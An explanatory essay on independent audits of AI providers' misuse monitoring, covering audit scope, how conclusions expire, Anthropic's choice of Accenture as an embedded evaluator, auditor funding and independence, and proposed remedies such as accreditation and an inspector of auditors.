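> This conclusion covers the app and the API, which carried 88% of conversations, from 1 January to 30 June. By agreement, we excluded zero-retention accounts (9%). A voice product (3%) launched too late for us to test. The provider refused to show us its notes on police referrals, so we give no opinion on referrals. It removed two passages about detection thresholds from the public version. We have read them, and they do not change our conclusion.

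A reader can calculate from these numbers that the auditor confirmed monitoring of about 85% of all conversations (0.97 × 0.88), which would not be clear from a headline of "97% monitored".

The statement also distinguishes three kinds of gap, which readers should treat differently. The auditor and provider agreed on the exclusion beforehand, perhaps for a good reason. The refusal is a scope limitation and should make readers suspicious. The redacted passages are the least worrying, because the auditor saw them. Brundage and colleagues want the report to give the reason for each exclusion, whether a shortage of time or a denial of access. They also want the auditor to attest that any public summary is fair, and an arbitrator to settle disputes over redactions.

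OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. That is useful, but readers also need to know what the missing passages covered and whether they affect the conclusion. METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5 is a better example in some respects. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR said it had not assessed whether the model follows its intended goals. METR also disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text.

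### Why a conclusion expires

Suppose an auditor finds in March that a provider's classifiers examine all traffic and catch 90% of planted cases. In April the provider launches a voice product that carries 10% of conversations and has no classifiers. In May an engineer raises a cut-off score, and the share caught on the other products falls to 70%. If misuse is equally common across products, the provider now catches 63% of it (0.9 × 0.7), but readers of the March report will still see 90%.

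An auditor's conclusion becomes less reliable over time, even if significant changes are rare. If each week brings a 5% chance of a change large enough to matter, a conclusion has about a 26% chance of still holding after six months and a 7% chance after a year, which is the interval between audits in Illinois.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them fails. For monitoring, the conditions might be that no new product carries more than 1% of traffic, that nobody has loosened a detection rule, and that the provider hasn't replaced its classifiers or the model its customers use. There is no agreement on how big a change must be before a condition fails. If the conditions are strict, the conclusion would lapse almost every week, but if they are loose, it would still look valid after the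 monitoring had deteriorated.

They would also base how often each part is checked on how quickly it changes. An auditor could examine governance and staffing once or twice a year, review the monitoring after each launch or serious incident, and leave the parts that change fastest to automated checks. A program could compare server and classifier counts every night, which would have exposed the voice product on its first day.

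Detection takes longer to check. If the auditor plants ten cases a week and recall is still 90%, there is a 7% chance that the monitoring catches seven or fewer in a given week, so one bad week is weak evidence that recall has fallen. If recall fell to 70%, the monitoring would typically catch 28 of the 40 cases planted over four weeks. The chance of catching so few at 90% recall is below 1 in 1,000.

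Besides costing money, continuous checks can make an auditor less independent. An auditor that tells the provider about every failed check gradually becomes part of the provider's own controls, and may end up auditing its own work.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator". Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The safeguard tests could cover the classifiers that monitor customers' use, but Anthropic did not mention human review or police referrals.

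Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty reported that Anthropic missed a great deal of misuse, Faculty's colleagues at Accenture would still have to sell clients services built on Claude.

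On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" assessors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the assessor;
- the assessor should have no other significant commercial business with them;
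- no payment or reward should depend on the findings.

Accenture clearly fails the second condition. The published terms contain no evidence that it fails the other two, since a company can fund an assessor directly without making the fee depend on the result.

Anthropic was fairly open about the weaknesses. It said it was funding the work itself because the work was important and urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the arrangement isn't exclusive, and Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic also argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help, which is plausible for monitoring business customers.

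Urgency explains why Anthropic is paying, but not why it chose a major business partner. It may have done so for the partner's size, since each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which no research nonprofit could match. In October, a six-person team from METR got employee-level access to Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab. For now, the auditors available to Anthropic seem to be either small teams with few commercial ties or large teams with many.

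Anthropic's control over publication may matter even more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that assessors should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic later told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. If Accenture counts as new, Anthropic could both pay for and approve Accenture's reports. A favourable conclusion would then deserve little weight, but a critical one would be quite convincing.

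### Who should pay the auditor?

Providers have the most money to fund audits and can start at once, but an auditor they pay will want the next contract. Brundage and colleagues think it isn't enough to make the fee independent of the result. Financial auditors also watch how much of their income comes from one client, typically using a limit of 10 or 15%. A small AI auditor would easily exceed that because there are so few frontier companies to audit. Accenture would presumably stay under that limit and still have its conflict of interest, so an auditor's other business needs checking too. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed barring assessors from working at two labs at once. That would protect trade secrets but make small auditors more dependent on a single client.

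An auditor funded by donations doesn't need a fee from the company it audits, but it may still have ties to the industry. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, lists its main donors publicly, and none provides most of its budget. But *The Launch of AVERI*, by its co-founder Brundage, discloses that the donors include some current and former employees of AI companies, and that several companies have offered AVERI free use of their models. A company can also still cut off a donor-funded auditor's access after a harsh report.

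A pooled fund would stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Even the smallest contribution would cover about ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, so money is not the main obstacle. However, membership would be voluntary, so a company could leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy would fix this. The proposal also relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to start the fund.

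A government can pay for an audit without depending on repeat business from the provider, and it can compel access. But officials may lack expertise or may want to favour a national champion. There are also mixed arrangements. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission might use its network of model evaluators to draw up a list of qualified reviewers, whom either the Commission or the companies could hire.

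Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. A compulsory levy, which is still only a proposal, would deal with most of these problems if the body that spent it also picked the auditor and if it were backed by a legal right to see records. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

### Audits as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure people rather than inform them. Organisations rearrange their work so that auditors can check it, and auditors then examine the system of controls more than the work itself. When an audited organisation fails, people usually demand more auditing rather than question its value.

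An auditor can easily check whether a provider's reviewers closed monitoring alerts within 24 hours, but it is very hard to check whether their decisions were correct. Suppose a provider makes the 24-hour target a condition of its audit, and reviewers respond by dismissing difficult cases quickly. The share of alerts closed on time could rise from 70% to 99% while the share of correct decisions fell from 90% to 75%. The audit result would improve as the monitoring got worse, without anyone lying. Everyone involved would also have a reason to continue, since the provider gets a certificate, the auditor gets a fee, and officials can say that the industry is inspected.

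Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to read instead of what is riskiest, and that companies will work towards any measure that becomes a target.

But some tests can't easily become rituals, because a bad system fails them. If a provider's classifiers miss 30 of 50 planted cases, good paperwork won't change that result. One way to judge an audit programme is to ask whether each test would have given a different result if the monitoring did not work. Reading the policy would give the same result either way, as Facebook's privacy assessments showed, while planted cases and replays of unfamiliar incidents would reveal the failure. Power's criticism therefore applies to most of the audits that current laws would produce, but it isn't a reason to give up on auditing.

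### Expecting more than the auditor examined

Even a rigorous audit can mislead people who see only its result. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit proves and what it does prove. A parent who hears that a chatbot's monitoring "passed its audit" may assume that the company would notice a child planning violence, when the auditor might have tested only the monitoring for malware and weapons research.

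A provider can miss many harmful conversations even if the auditor has tested everything. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 harmful conversations a week and an auditor correctly confirms that its monitoring catches 90% of them. The provider will miss about 100 a week, or 5,200 a year, and some of those may end in serious harm. When one does, the public will conclude that the auditor was incompetent or corrupt. Until then, customers and officials may watch the provider less closely than they would have without the audit, in which case the audit could do more harm than good.

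Few people read an auditor's caveats, so they help less than auditors would like. The results also apply to fewer situations than they appear to. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that evaluation results are very informative beyond the settings tested. This difficulty also applies to results from planted cases.

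Auditors could make their conclusions much harder to misunderstand by reporting results for each kind of misuse instead of a single overall pass. For example, "Caught 45 of 50 planted malware requests; violent threats not tested" is still short enough for a headline. Publishing how many harmful requests the monitoring is expected to miss would also help, though providers would strongly object.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

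Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors, but it would not help if the client chose the questions. PwC, for example, had strong credentials when it assessed Facebook. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with specialisms such as cybersecurity, and suggest training academics to enlarge the pool of auditors. Accreditation would matter most if the FRONTIER Act passed and independent verification became a field of its own, as an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) predicts. A growing market would also attract firms that sell quick, shallow audits, which Brundage wants to prevent.

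An inspector of auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, could do more to keep audits from becoming rituals. Brundage and colleagues want it to be able to revoke credentials and to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the first auditor reported 90% recall and the second found 60% with new test cases, the inspector would have found a discrepancy that no review of working papers could show. There are so few frontier companies that it could realistically repeat part of every audit. If the inspector merely read files, it would only add another layer of checking, as Power's followers could object. The AI industry or a government might also capture it, so the proposal includes board members from outside the AI and auditing industries and a role for several governments.

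Auditors could immediately start publishing what they couldn't check, without a new law, if their contracts allow it. Of the three remedies, only this one directly addresses the expectation gap. If TD Bank's testers had published that 92% of transactions went unmonitored, few readers would have been reassured by the rest of what they published. Disclosing these limits would also make reviews easier to compare, which is difficult when, as Mother Jones noted, OpenAI gives each assessor different amounts of time and access.

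Providers will object that a list of gaps would guide misusers. The auditor can usually avoid this by publishing the size of each gap and the reason for it, such as "9% of conversations, excluded by contract", without naming the product. The auditor can't list a product that the provider concealed, so at AAL-1 and AAL-2 the report should also state how the auditor compiled the list of products and whether anyone outside the safety team confirmed it.
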